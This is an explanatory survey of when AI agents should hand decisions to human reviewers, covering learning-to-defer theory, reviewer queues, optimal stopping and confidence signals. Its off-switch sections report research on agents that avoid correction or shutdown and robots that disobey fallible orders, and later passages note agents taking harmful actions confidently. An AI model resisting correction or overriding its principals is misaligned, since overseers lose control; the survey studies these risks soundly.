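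Consistency is a limited guarantee because real models can't represent every possible rule. A second property, realizable consistency, covers part of this gap. It means that if some combination of model and handoff rule within the developer's chosen class makes no errors, training on the surrogate will find one that makes almost none. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) develops losses with both properties. These losses can also include a fixed penalty for each query to the human, in addition to a penalty for the human's errors.

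### When a team can beat both of its members

A human and a machine are complementary if together they have a lower average loss than either has alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when this can happen. They divide cases into types and assign the human and the machine a loss on each type. The combined loss on each type is a weighted average of the two, where the human's weight reflects how much their judgement counts. That weight is 1 in a full handoff and 0 when the system keeps the case. With an approval prompt, it may fall in between, because the reviewer sees what the agent proposed.

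They prove that complementarity is impossible under any of these conditions:

- The human's loss is the same on every type of case, and so is the machine's.
- One of them is at least as good as the other on every type.
- The human's weight is the same on every type.

Version 1 of the example meets the second condition because the model beats the human on both easy and hard cases. The best policy in that version is never to hand off, unless the designer can find a narrower type of case on which the human does better. The third condition covers random handoffs.

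Donahue and colleagues also give an exact condition for success. Let H and A be the average losses of the human and the machine, with A the lower. The combination beats both when

(H − A) × (average weight) < covariance of the weight with (a − A) − (h_loss − H)

where a and h_loss are the two losses on a given type. The right-hand side is large if the human gets more weight on cases where the machine does unusually badly and the human doesn't. In the example, H − A is 0.10 and the human takes a fifth of the cases, so the left side is 0.02. On the hard cases in version 2, the model's error rate is 20 points above its average and the human's is 10 points below. The gap of 0.30, multiplied by a fifth, gives 0.06. Subtracting 0.02 leaves 0.04, which is the four errors saved per hundred cases. In version 1 both error rates are 20 points above average, so the right side is zero and the handoff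 adds two errors.

Plain handoffs lead to fewer errors than using the machine alone only if the human makes fewer errors than the machine would on the cases handed off. They lead to fewer errors than using the human alone only if the machine makes fewer errors than the human would on the cases it keeps.

A human and a machine can do better together than either does alone even when both do worse on the same type of case, if one does much worse on those cases than the other. Donahue and colleagues give an example of this. In another example, doctors misjudge the severity of a disease by 0.75 grades on average and an algorithm by 0.5. If the doctors rely on the algorithm mostly where it is weaker, their average error with its help is 0.79. If they rely on it mostly where it is stronger, their error is 0.53, which is still worse than the algorithm alone. With the same pattern of reliance but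 a bigger difference in strengths, it falls to 0.45.

Complementarity also limits who can benefit, because at least one type of case must do no better under the combination than with the human alone. If every type did better, the machine would have to be better than the human on every type, and then the machine alone would be at least as good as the combination. In the last version of the doctors' example, the average error falls from 1.15 to 0.44 for half the patients and rises from 0.35 to 0.46 for the other half. Mozannar and Sontag found a sharper effect in a test on detecting offensive tweets. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer, but 0.45 when a system chose between them by comparing their confidence. With another simulated reviewer, who made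 more mistakes on the other tweets, the combined system's gap fell to 0.15. A designer has to measure the fairness of the whole system, because the fairness of the classifier and the reviewer doesn't predict it.

Donahue and colleagues assume that the combined loss on each type of case lies between the human's and the machine's. This excludes teamwork that does better than either would alone, such as when an agent finds out who owns a job and a reviewer knows that the owner still needs it. It also excludes confusion, where a reviewer who would have been right alone and an agent that was nearly right do worse together than either would alone.

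### Learning how good the reviewer is

All of these rules need an estimate of h for each kind of case, and human decisions with known right answers are scarce. About 20 test cases are enough to tell a reviewer who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, by the standard sample-size formula with 5% significance and 80% power. Telling 75% from 70% takes more than 600, and the designer needs that many for every kind of case where the decision whether to hand off is close.

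Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to train a handoff system with few human labels. They used real people's classifications of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to train a model that predicts when a typical person errs, then used its predictions to fill in the missing labels on the 50,000 training pictures. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the typical person alone and 95.1% for a system that compared separately trained confidence scores. But their training objective did not penalize handoffs, and the system handed off 48% of the pictures, while the confidence system handed off 21%. That is about 23 extra reviews for each extra error prevented, so the simpler confidence system would have been the better choice wherever preventing an error is worth less than the effort of 23 reviews.

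Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. If the reviewers differ, pooling hides the information that the rule needs, so the designer should estimate h separately for each reviewer, find the one with the highest h after subtracting the cost of that person's time, and compare the result with p. A database engineer might be the right person to review a risky deletion but not a refund. Several papers extend the theory in this direction. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) deals with surrogate losses for choosing among several experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary while the system is learning, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers systems that also give advice to the chosen expert. Each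 additional reviewer makes the shortage of labels worse, because few organisations can have everyone judge the same cases.

### Limited time and changing accuracy

Reviewers can only take so many cases. If the limit binds, the best use of their time is on the cases with the largest h − p, the improvement from handing off. These may not be the cases where the agent is least confident. Suppose the 20 hard cases in version 2 consist of two kinds:

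| | Model right | Human right | Errors prevented by handing off all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ambiguous requests | 75% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Ten technical plans | 65% | 80% | 1.5 |

If the human has time to review only ten cases, a confidence rule picks the technical plans and leaves 8.5 errors in total, while picking the ambiguous requests leaves 7.5. The designer can make the original rule pick the ambiguous requests by raising the penalty for a review until only ten cases qualify, which here means setting it between 15% and 25% of the penalty for an error. In their survey of uncertainty, Lin and colleagues similarly argue that the key question for agents is whether intervening would change the outcome, rather than how likely the agent is to fail. An agent may be very likely to fail at a task where no available reviewer could help.

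Handoffs may also change the reviewer's accuracy. Madras and colleagues, like Mozannar and Sontag, treat the human as a fixed source of answers, usually measured on an ordinary mix of cases. After deployment, the reviewer sees only the cases the system passes on. Someone who was 90% accurate on hard cases scattered among easy ones may tire when every case is hard, or may improve with practice and more time per case. In version 2, a fall from 90% to 70% would eliminate the benefit.

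If accuracy depends on workload, applying the rule to each case separately leads to too many handoffs. Suppose a reviewer's accuracy on every hard case starts at 100% and falls by one percentage point for each case handed off. With all 20 cases, the reviewer is 80% accurate, still better than the model's 70%, so the rule would hand off all of them and prevent 2 errors. With 15 cases, the reviewer is 85% accurate and prevents 2.25 errors. Handing off the last five cases prevents 0.5 errors on those cases but adds 0.75 errors on the other fifteen.

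Applied work on agents has so far mostly avoided these problems by simulating the people. In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated household robot to decide whether to ask a question before helping, using learning to defer as one of several methods. Versions that could ask were generally more consistent at inferring what a person intended than versions that always acted. *PACT* scores a robot by its accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step, so a robot that is right 70% of the time without asking needs to reach 84% to justify one question every five steps. The simulated people had stable habits, and the score penalizes a question that interrupts dinner the same as any other.

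### The off-switch game

In learning to defer, a designer sets the rule. A different line of theory asks whether an agent that could avoid human control would have any reason to accept it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that has an action in mind and a person who can switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Their main result rests on these premises:

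- The robot's only goal is to maximize the person's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for that person.
- The robot is uncertain how much utility the action has.
- The person knows, and allows the action exactly when its utility is not negative.
- Waiting costs nothing.

Under these assumptions, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the action is good, the person allows it and the robot loses nothing by waiting. If it is bad, the person stops it and the utility is zero instead of negative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both cases.

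In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice, and believes that the utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, with an average utility of 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses, with a utility of 0, so asking has an expected utility of 18. If the assistant is more confident that Alice would want the hotel and puts the range at −10 to 90, the expected utility is 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking.

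The result weakens quickly if Alice makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the stakes. In the first case, asking is worth 18 − 26e, which is better than booking as long as e is below 31%. In the second, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, and an error rate of 1.3% is enough to make booking without asking better. A confident agent that aims only for the best expected outcome will therefore act without asking unless the reviewer is extremely reliable.

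Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about the action's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance of a correction)

The slope is how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better. A correction is a decision that overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. Uncertainty and a discerning reviewer both favour waiting. If the reviewer approves everything, both terms are zero for an action that the robot expects to be good, so waiting has no advantage and any delay would make acting the better choice. The other extreme is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler would use a stop button almost at random, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think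 it would be irresponsible to offer one.

A designer could make the robot more uncertain so that it waits more often, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants proposes worse actions. In simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions available.

### Orders from a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the problem to a person who gives a series of orders. The robot can follow each order literally, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and act on that. The paper proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person sometimes gives a mistaken order, a robot with a correct model of human behaviour does better by occasionally disobeying. The worse the person's orders are, the more the robot can gain from this in the long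 run, although it also learns what the person wants more slowly.

The argument depends on the robot having a correct model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always followed orders. For example, an agent that judges a deletion only by disk space saved would treat an order to keep old files as a mistake. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim in the long term for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

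They also propose a way to check whether the robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys for an initial period and counts how often its own estimate, based on a single order, would have led it to do the same. One type of estimate should agree with nearly every sensible first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, this check reduced the harm from missing features and did not worsen long-run results when the model was complete.

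### Objections to the off-switch result

One objection is that the person may lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent may do better in this case by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, an agent has code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, either the old or the new. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, while new code crashes the old one. If the agent always asks, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking but asks about new code, the average is 1.75.

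A better approval prompt would solve the problem in this example. If the agent could tell the user which kind of code it had, the user could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person only somewhat more information, or letting the person and the agent communicate a little, can lead the best-performing agent to defer less, though this never lowers the expected payoff.

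Neth questions whether agents would value the person's answer. The proof resembles a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. That theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent designed to be cautious about worst cases can prefer to avoid information that might mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly. This seems less worrying for present-day agents than reviewer error because, as Neth acknowledges, nothing in how developers build them obviously corresponds to such decision rules.

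*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies three other premises: the game is played once, the person is rational and the person's feedback is free. Small changes to any of them can produce an agent that avoids correction. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether the result holds when several agents interact. If two rival agents each expect the other to act without asking, both may act to avoid falling behind, even though either one, on its own, would have waited for approval.

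*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises what may be the most practical objection. The off-switch result depends on the agent having the right beliefs about what people want, but people most need an off switch when the agent's design contains a mistake. Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified piece of the software works correctly. The same reasoning applies to the rule p < h − c_l/c_w. An agent that overestimates p or underestimates h will keep the cases it most needs to hand off. For actions that could do severe harm, a fixed requirement to ask is therefore safer than leaving the comparison to the agent.

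## Theory: when to hand off during a long task with few reviewers

The rules so far treat each decision separately, but on a long task an unsure agent can also continue and decide later whether to hand off. Each extra step gives it more evidence about whether the work is going well. For instance, an agent that has to cancel a job can look up who owns the likely candidates before it deletes any. But each step can also do damage, and a handoff after a wrong deletion can't prevent it. Lin and colleagues argue that a confidence score for the final step comes too late, because agents can make mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly.

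### Waiting for more evidence

Mathematicians call a choice between stopping now and paying to learn more an optimal stopping problem. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies this idea to a language model that can pass its task to a stronger model partway through an answer. The previous section's rule for a fallible reviewer still applies, with p as the first model's current chance of finishing with a right answer and h as the helper's chance of being right. The only change is that finishing alone now also costs r × k, where r is the number of steps remaining and k the cost of each. Handing off is therefore cheaper than finishing alone when

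p < h − c_l/c_w + r × k/c_w

In Shaikh's main example, the helper is right 90% of the time, and the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer (c_w), 0.15 for a handoff (c_l) and 0.002 for each of 40 steps. After the first step, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002, or 82.8%. By the last step, it falls to 75% because a handoff no longer saves any work.

The rule compares handing off now with never handing off, and leaves out the option of handing off later. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of success after the first step. The expected loss is 0.25 from handing off, including the 10% chance that the helper is wrong, and 0.478 from finishing alone, so the model hands off under the rule. But suppose ten more steps, which add 0.02 to the loss, would show for certain whether the answer will be right. The model would then finish alone in 60% of cases, adding another 0.058, and hand off in the other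 40%, adding 0.25. The expected loss from waiting is about 0.155, much less than the 0.25 from handing off immediately.

Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, where the model can only answer or hand off. At each earlier step, Shaikh compares the cost of handing off with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of following the best policy afterwards. The best policy still uses a threshold at each step, provided that the signals at different steps are independent given whether the answer will be right. In a simulation with these costs, the best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the task and jumped to 75% at the end. The simple rule handed off 68% of tasks, most of them after a single step, and 93.4% of final answers were right. The best policy handed off 40% of tasks, and 96.0% of final answers were right.

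Waiting was this valuable because each step cost little and the signals were informative. When Shaikh raised the cost of each step tenfold, the best policy was to hand off almost at once. The signals also have to be reliable. When 30% of the failing tasks gave the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed off less often because those failures looked like successes.

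### If the helper is a person

Shaikh's helper is a stronger model that is always available, costs the same at every step and is equally reliable on every task. The comparison between handing off now, later or never also applies when the helper is a person, but a person's availability, cost and reliability are all likely to vary.

A helper may do much worse on the cases handed off than on average, as in the hundred-case example. Shaikh found this even with a small coding model and a larger one from the same family, tested on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 81% of all the tasks but only 56% of those the smaller one had failed.

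A handoff may also take more of the reviewer's time later in the task, because a person who takes over at step 35 has more to read than one who takes over at step 5. This is a reason to hand off earlier, but the value of further evidence is a reason to wait. The term for remaining work matters less, since an agent's computing time usually costs little compared with a reviewer's time.

### Actions that cannot be undone

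In Shaikh's model, a bad step does no harm until the final answer, so the only downside to waiting is having to run more steps. Suppose instead that the agent does irreparable damage in some failing tasks during the ten extra steps in the example above. If that damage is as bad as a wrong answer, waiting is still better as long as the damage happens in fewer than about 32% of failing tasks. If it is ten times as bad, the limit is about 2%.

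This suggests doing the reversible steps first and handing off just before the first irreversible one, when the agent has as much evidence as it can safely collect. The agent that has to cancel a job would look up the owners, then ask before deleting. This works only if the agent or its developer can tell which steps are irreversible and the agent waits for the answer.

### Guarantees for agents that ask a mentor

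An agent that learns only by trial and error can't find out which actions are disastrous without trying them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor instead. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these chances, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is their product across all steps. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's overall chance should approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks should approach zero.

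Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of steps approaching zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right action, so an answer about one region doesn't help with another. The agent has to guess in the regions it never asked about. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but an agent that takes a 0.1% risk 5,000 times has less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

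A guarantee is possible under two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The second is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and asks the mentor unless they have already chosen that action in a similar enough situation. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and the check for similar situations limits how bad each one can be. A check like this can catch an agent that is confident in an unfamiliar situation, which a confidence threshold would miss.

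*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that also have to achieve a goal. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point, so an agent that gets stuck in a bad state early keeps falling further behind. The agent's average shortfall per step still approaches zero as the task gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

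The number of questions can nevertheless be enormous. The upper limit grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require:

| Dimensions | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | about 530,000 | 53% |
| 100 | about 930,000 | 93% |

The guarantee also tightens slowly. With ten dimensions, halving the limit on the agent's added risk of catastrophe takes about four million times as many steps. An agent might do better than these worst-case limits, especially if it starts with past data, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor would delete the wrong job, the agent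 may learn to do the same.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses pessimism to decide when a mentor should take over. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes control whenever the agent's predicted reward falls below a fixed level, and also at random times so that the agent can learn. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps, and that it doesn't cause any kind of event with a simple enough description before a mentor has done so. The mentor only has to know a safe way to proceed, which is easier than recognising every dangerous action.

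The mentor's share of the work approaches zero here too, but the decline can be very slow. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, random takeovers alone, on the schedule in the proof, would still put a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps.

All these results assume a mentor who is available at every step. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, doubt that every deployed agent can have a human supervisor, and study an agent whose only alternative to acting is to do nothing. They prove that if every situation is far from what the agent knows, no algorithm can guarantee good results, and the agent should never act. Doing nothing also gives the agent no information, so without a mentor it can't discover that it was too cautious.

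### One reviewer for many agents

When several agents share a reviewer, each handoff makes the other agents wait. Suppose a reviewer can clear 30 cases an hour on average. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random, review times vary randomly, and the reviewer takes cases in order. The average time from arrival to decision, in minutes, is then 60 divided by (30 − arrivals per hour).

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer busy | Average time per case | Cases taking over ten minutes |
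|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 85% |

The last column matters when a request has a default answer. If the default is to go ahead after ten minutes, then at 27 arrivals an hour, 61% of the actions handed off would go ahead without a reviewer's decision, including harmful ones.

The table also implies that a handoff adds more delay when the reviewer is busier. When 15 cases arrive an hour, one more raises the average time per case from 4 to 4.3 minutes, but when 27 arrive, one more raises it from 20 to 30 minutes. In the busier queue, a case that takes two minutes to review adds 270 minutes of waiting across the other 27. A designer who counts only the two minutes of review time in c_l will therefore hand off too many cases when the queue is long.

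### Asking while there is other work to do

Waiting wastes less time if the agent has something else to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who can answer their questions. In each period, an agent can search its records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it, even while its question is waiting for the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

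One might expect an agent with other work to put off asking, but Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. In one example, a search costs 0.1 and has a 50% chance of finding the answer, and the person is available in half of all periods. Each period of delay costs 1, as does sending a question or answering one. The expected total costs are:

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
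| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search first, because a search takes little effort and may spare the person an interruption. An agent with other work should ask first, because the person might answer while it works, whereas searching would delay that work. The chance that the person has to answer a question is 50% when the agent has no other work and 75% when it does.

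The result depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If the person turns out to be unavailable, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. If it couldn't search after asking, asking first would cost 4.00, so it would search first. Letting agents withdraw questions therefore lowers the total cost in this example but gives the person more questions to answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't judge agents solely by how rarely they ask.

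The model also calculates the loss when one question delays another. Suppose two agents can't continue until the same person helps them. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 on one task and 1 on the other, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other question then waits two extra periods on average, for a loss of 2.

Adding a third task can change which question the person should answer first. In another example, the agent on an urgent task will probably find its own answer, while the agent on a less urgent task probably won't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should take the urgent one first. But if a third task needs an answer that only the person can give, the person should start with the less urgent of the original two. The urgent task's agent will probably find its answer in the meantime, which frees the person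 for the third task. No priority score calculated separately for each task can give the right order in both cases.

Agents that ignore the delays they cause tend to ask a person too often. Wang and colleagues compared them in simulations with a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. This policy reduced total costs by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. They also ran a trial in which language-model agents chose suppliers and a script played the person. When searches were costly, the policy reduced costs by an average of 11.2% if the person was available a quarter of the time, but did not reduce them if the person was always available. The 11.2% average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely among them.

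These costs include only delay and effort, not harm. In the model, every answer is right and no agent acts on a guess. In practice, a long queue may tempt a developer to let agents guess, which could do more damage than the delay.

### An experiment on timing

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of missing information changes during a task. They gave agents 84 tasks that each lacked a piece of information, then supplied it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. In comparison runs, they supplied it at the start or not at all. The agents could not ask questions, so the researchers could measure the value of the information separately from the agents' ability to notice that they needed it. They tested four models in over 6,000 runs.

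The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was the task's goal or the data to use.

| Missing | Benchmark | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
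|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Goal | SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Goal | TheAgentCompany | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Data | MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Data | SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Data | TheAgentCompany | 19% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 29% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, while agents that learned it late did no better than those that never learned it. Information about data lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the work depends on the missing information. A wrong goal affects nearly every later step, while an agent can often find the right data by exploring. This fits the stopping problem, where waiting is worthwhile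 only if it brings evidence. More steps may show whether the agent can finish the task, but they are less likely to show what the user wanted.

The evidence for a sharp early deadline is thin. The MCP-Atlas result for goals comes from 18 combinations of task and model, and the fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of five successes. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at 90% succeeded far more often than those that never did, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' claim that information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never received it. However, some SWE-Bench Pro tasks take a single action, so all five timings coincide, which makes timing seem less important than it may be. On TheAgentCompany, the models failed so often that timing could hardly make a difference.

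Agents did waste work when information came late. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the information came 10% of the way through the task to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. Some of those actions may still have taught the agent something useful, so these figures are upper limits on the wasted work.

In a separate set of 300 sessions, three models from 2025 could ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models asked too late about goals. But these sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information had no visible effect on success, so they don't show that asking late made the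 models less likely to succeed.

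## Measurements: whether the signals that trigger handoff track errors

The rules so far compare an estimate with a threshold, and most of them assume that the estimate is accurate. To test this, researchers record a signal, such as an agent's stated confidence, on many tasks and check which tasks the agent got wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that reports 80% confidence on every case and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless as a trigger because any threshold would hand off either every case or none. A trigger also needs discrimination, which means higher confidence on the cases the model gets right than on those it gets wrong.

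The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups cases by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If an agent reports 90% confidence on five cases and gets three right, the gap is 30 percentage points. If it reports 60% on another five and gets three right, the gap is zero. The ECE is then 15 points, or 0.15.

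The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of failures a trigger flags against the share of successes it flags, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. If two successes have confidence of 90% and 70%, and two failures have 80% and 60%, the success ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The model that always reports 80% scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

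Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. A developer with enough past outcomes can replace each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level. This keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't help the signal separate successes from failures.

### What each signal measures

| Signal | How a system computes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, or measure how widely it spread probability over alternatives (entropy) | The model's output probabilities |
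| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 | Text output only |
| Agreement | Repeat a step or a task and count how often the results match | Several runs |
| Probe | Train a small classifier to predict failure from the model's internal activations | Internal states and runs with known outcomes |
| Action classifier | Have a second model read the proposed action and label it safe or risky | A second model |
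| Fixed rule | Check the action against a list, such as deletions and payments | A list |

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) argues that stated confidence is often the only practical measure of uncertainty for agents built on commercial models. Most providers don't expose probabilities or internal states, and repeating every step is slow and expensive.

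Token probabilities depend on wording, so entropy can be high even when the likely outputs give the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Shaikh also warns against reading entropy as the probability of failure, because a model can give a wrong answer with low entropy. Developers have to use past runs to estimate how often the agent fails at a given level of entropy. Measuring agreement between samples avoids the wording problem if the system groups them by meaning, but actions are harder to group. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while the same command may have a different effect once the environment has changed. Repeating a run to measure agreement also repeats its side effects, such as deleting a file.

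Token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement and probes detect uncertainty. Fixed rules and action classifiers, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can detect consequences. The difference matters because a confident agent can still be about to do harm. It may be wrong, or it may be right that a harmful action will complete the task. For example, deleting a colleague's job would free up the computing time that a user asked for.

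A fixed rule has the opposite weakness, since a rule about deletions also triggers handoff for every harmless deletion. The two kinds of signal work best together, when the type of action sets the threshold and the uncertainty signal determines whether a case meets it. For the most dangerous actions, Lin and colleagues describe withholding whole classes of irreversible operations before the agent starts. This can limit the worst harm even when confidence estimates are inaccurate.

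A single confidence score also mixes doubts that call for different responses. An agent may be unsure which of many similar products to choose, or it may be unsure what the user wants, which only the user can resolve. Matsnev asked models to score their confidence in the action and their uncertainty about the request separately, and had the agent ask the user when uncertainty about the request was high. In a test on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, agents using both scores were better at deciding when to ask than agents using a single confidence score. Their F1 score, which penalizes both needless and missed questions, was 73% higher on average.

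### Confidence over a whole run

Most methods for measuring uncertainty come from work on single answers. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers to see what exists for agents, and classified them by the source of the uncertainty, the method and the stage of the agent's work. They list five sources, each with its own remedy:

- Ambiguity in the task, which the agent can resolve by asking.
- Missing knowledge, which calls for looking something up or handing off.
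- Unreliable tools, whose results the agent can check against another source.
- Errors carried over from earlier steps, which call for replanning or going back.
- Unreliable claims from other agents, which the system should weigh by their source.

Methods for estimating an agent's uncertainty include those developed for single answers, such as stated confidence and repeated sampling, and three families specific to agents: combining uncertainty across steps, using it to decide when to abstain or defer, and training on it. They are applied at stages of an agent's work ranging from planning and tool use to memory and coordination between agents. Research is concentrated where single-answer methods transfer easily. The most common combination of method and stage is repeated sampling applied to document retrieval, with 18 papers. Lin and colleagues found no shared collection of agent runs from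 different fields for comparing estimates of whether a whole run succeeds.

In one proposed protocol, the agent states at every step the probability that the whole task will succeed, and the researcher later compares these forecasts with the outcome. Pooling all steps gives one calibration error, but underconfidence at the start can cancel overconfidence at the end. The protocol therefore also reports average confidence minus the actual success rate at each stage of the run. It compares the agent's forecasts with a baseline forecast based only on the number of steps taken. The researcher estimates margins of error by resampling whole runs, because all the steps in a run share one outcome.

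Lin and colleagues applied the protocol to two tasks. HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining facts from several documents, and its runs averaged about three steps. ALFWorld is a simulated household where a run can last 50 steps.

| Task and model | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
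| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four became much more overconfident late in the run, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 forecasts. On ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going near the limit fail, but the agents did not lower their forecasts to match.

This is also why counting steps worked so well on ALFWorld. The step count had an AUROC of about 0.76 with both models, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's stated confidence and 0.29 for Llama's. Llama's score is below 0.5 because it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, stated confidence was clearly better than the step count for Gemini and about equal to it for Qwen. Developers should therefore compare any confidence signal with a step count, which is trivial to compute.

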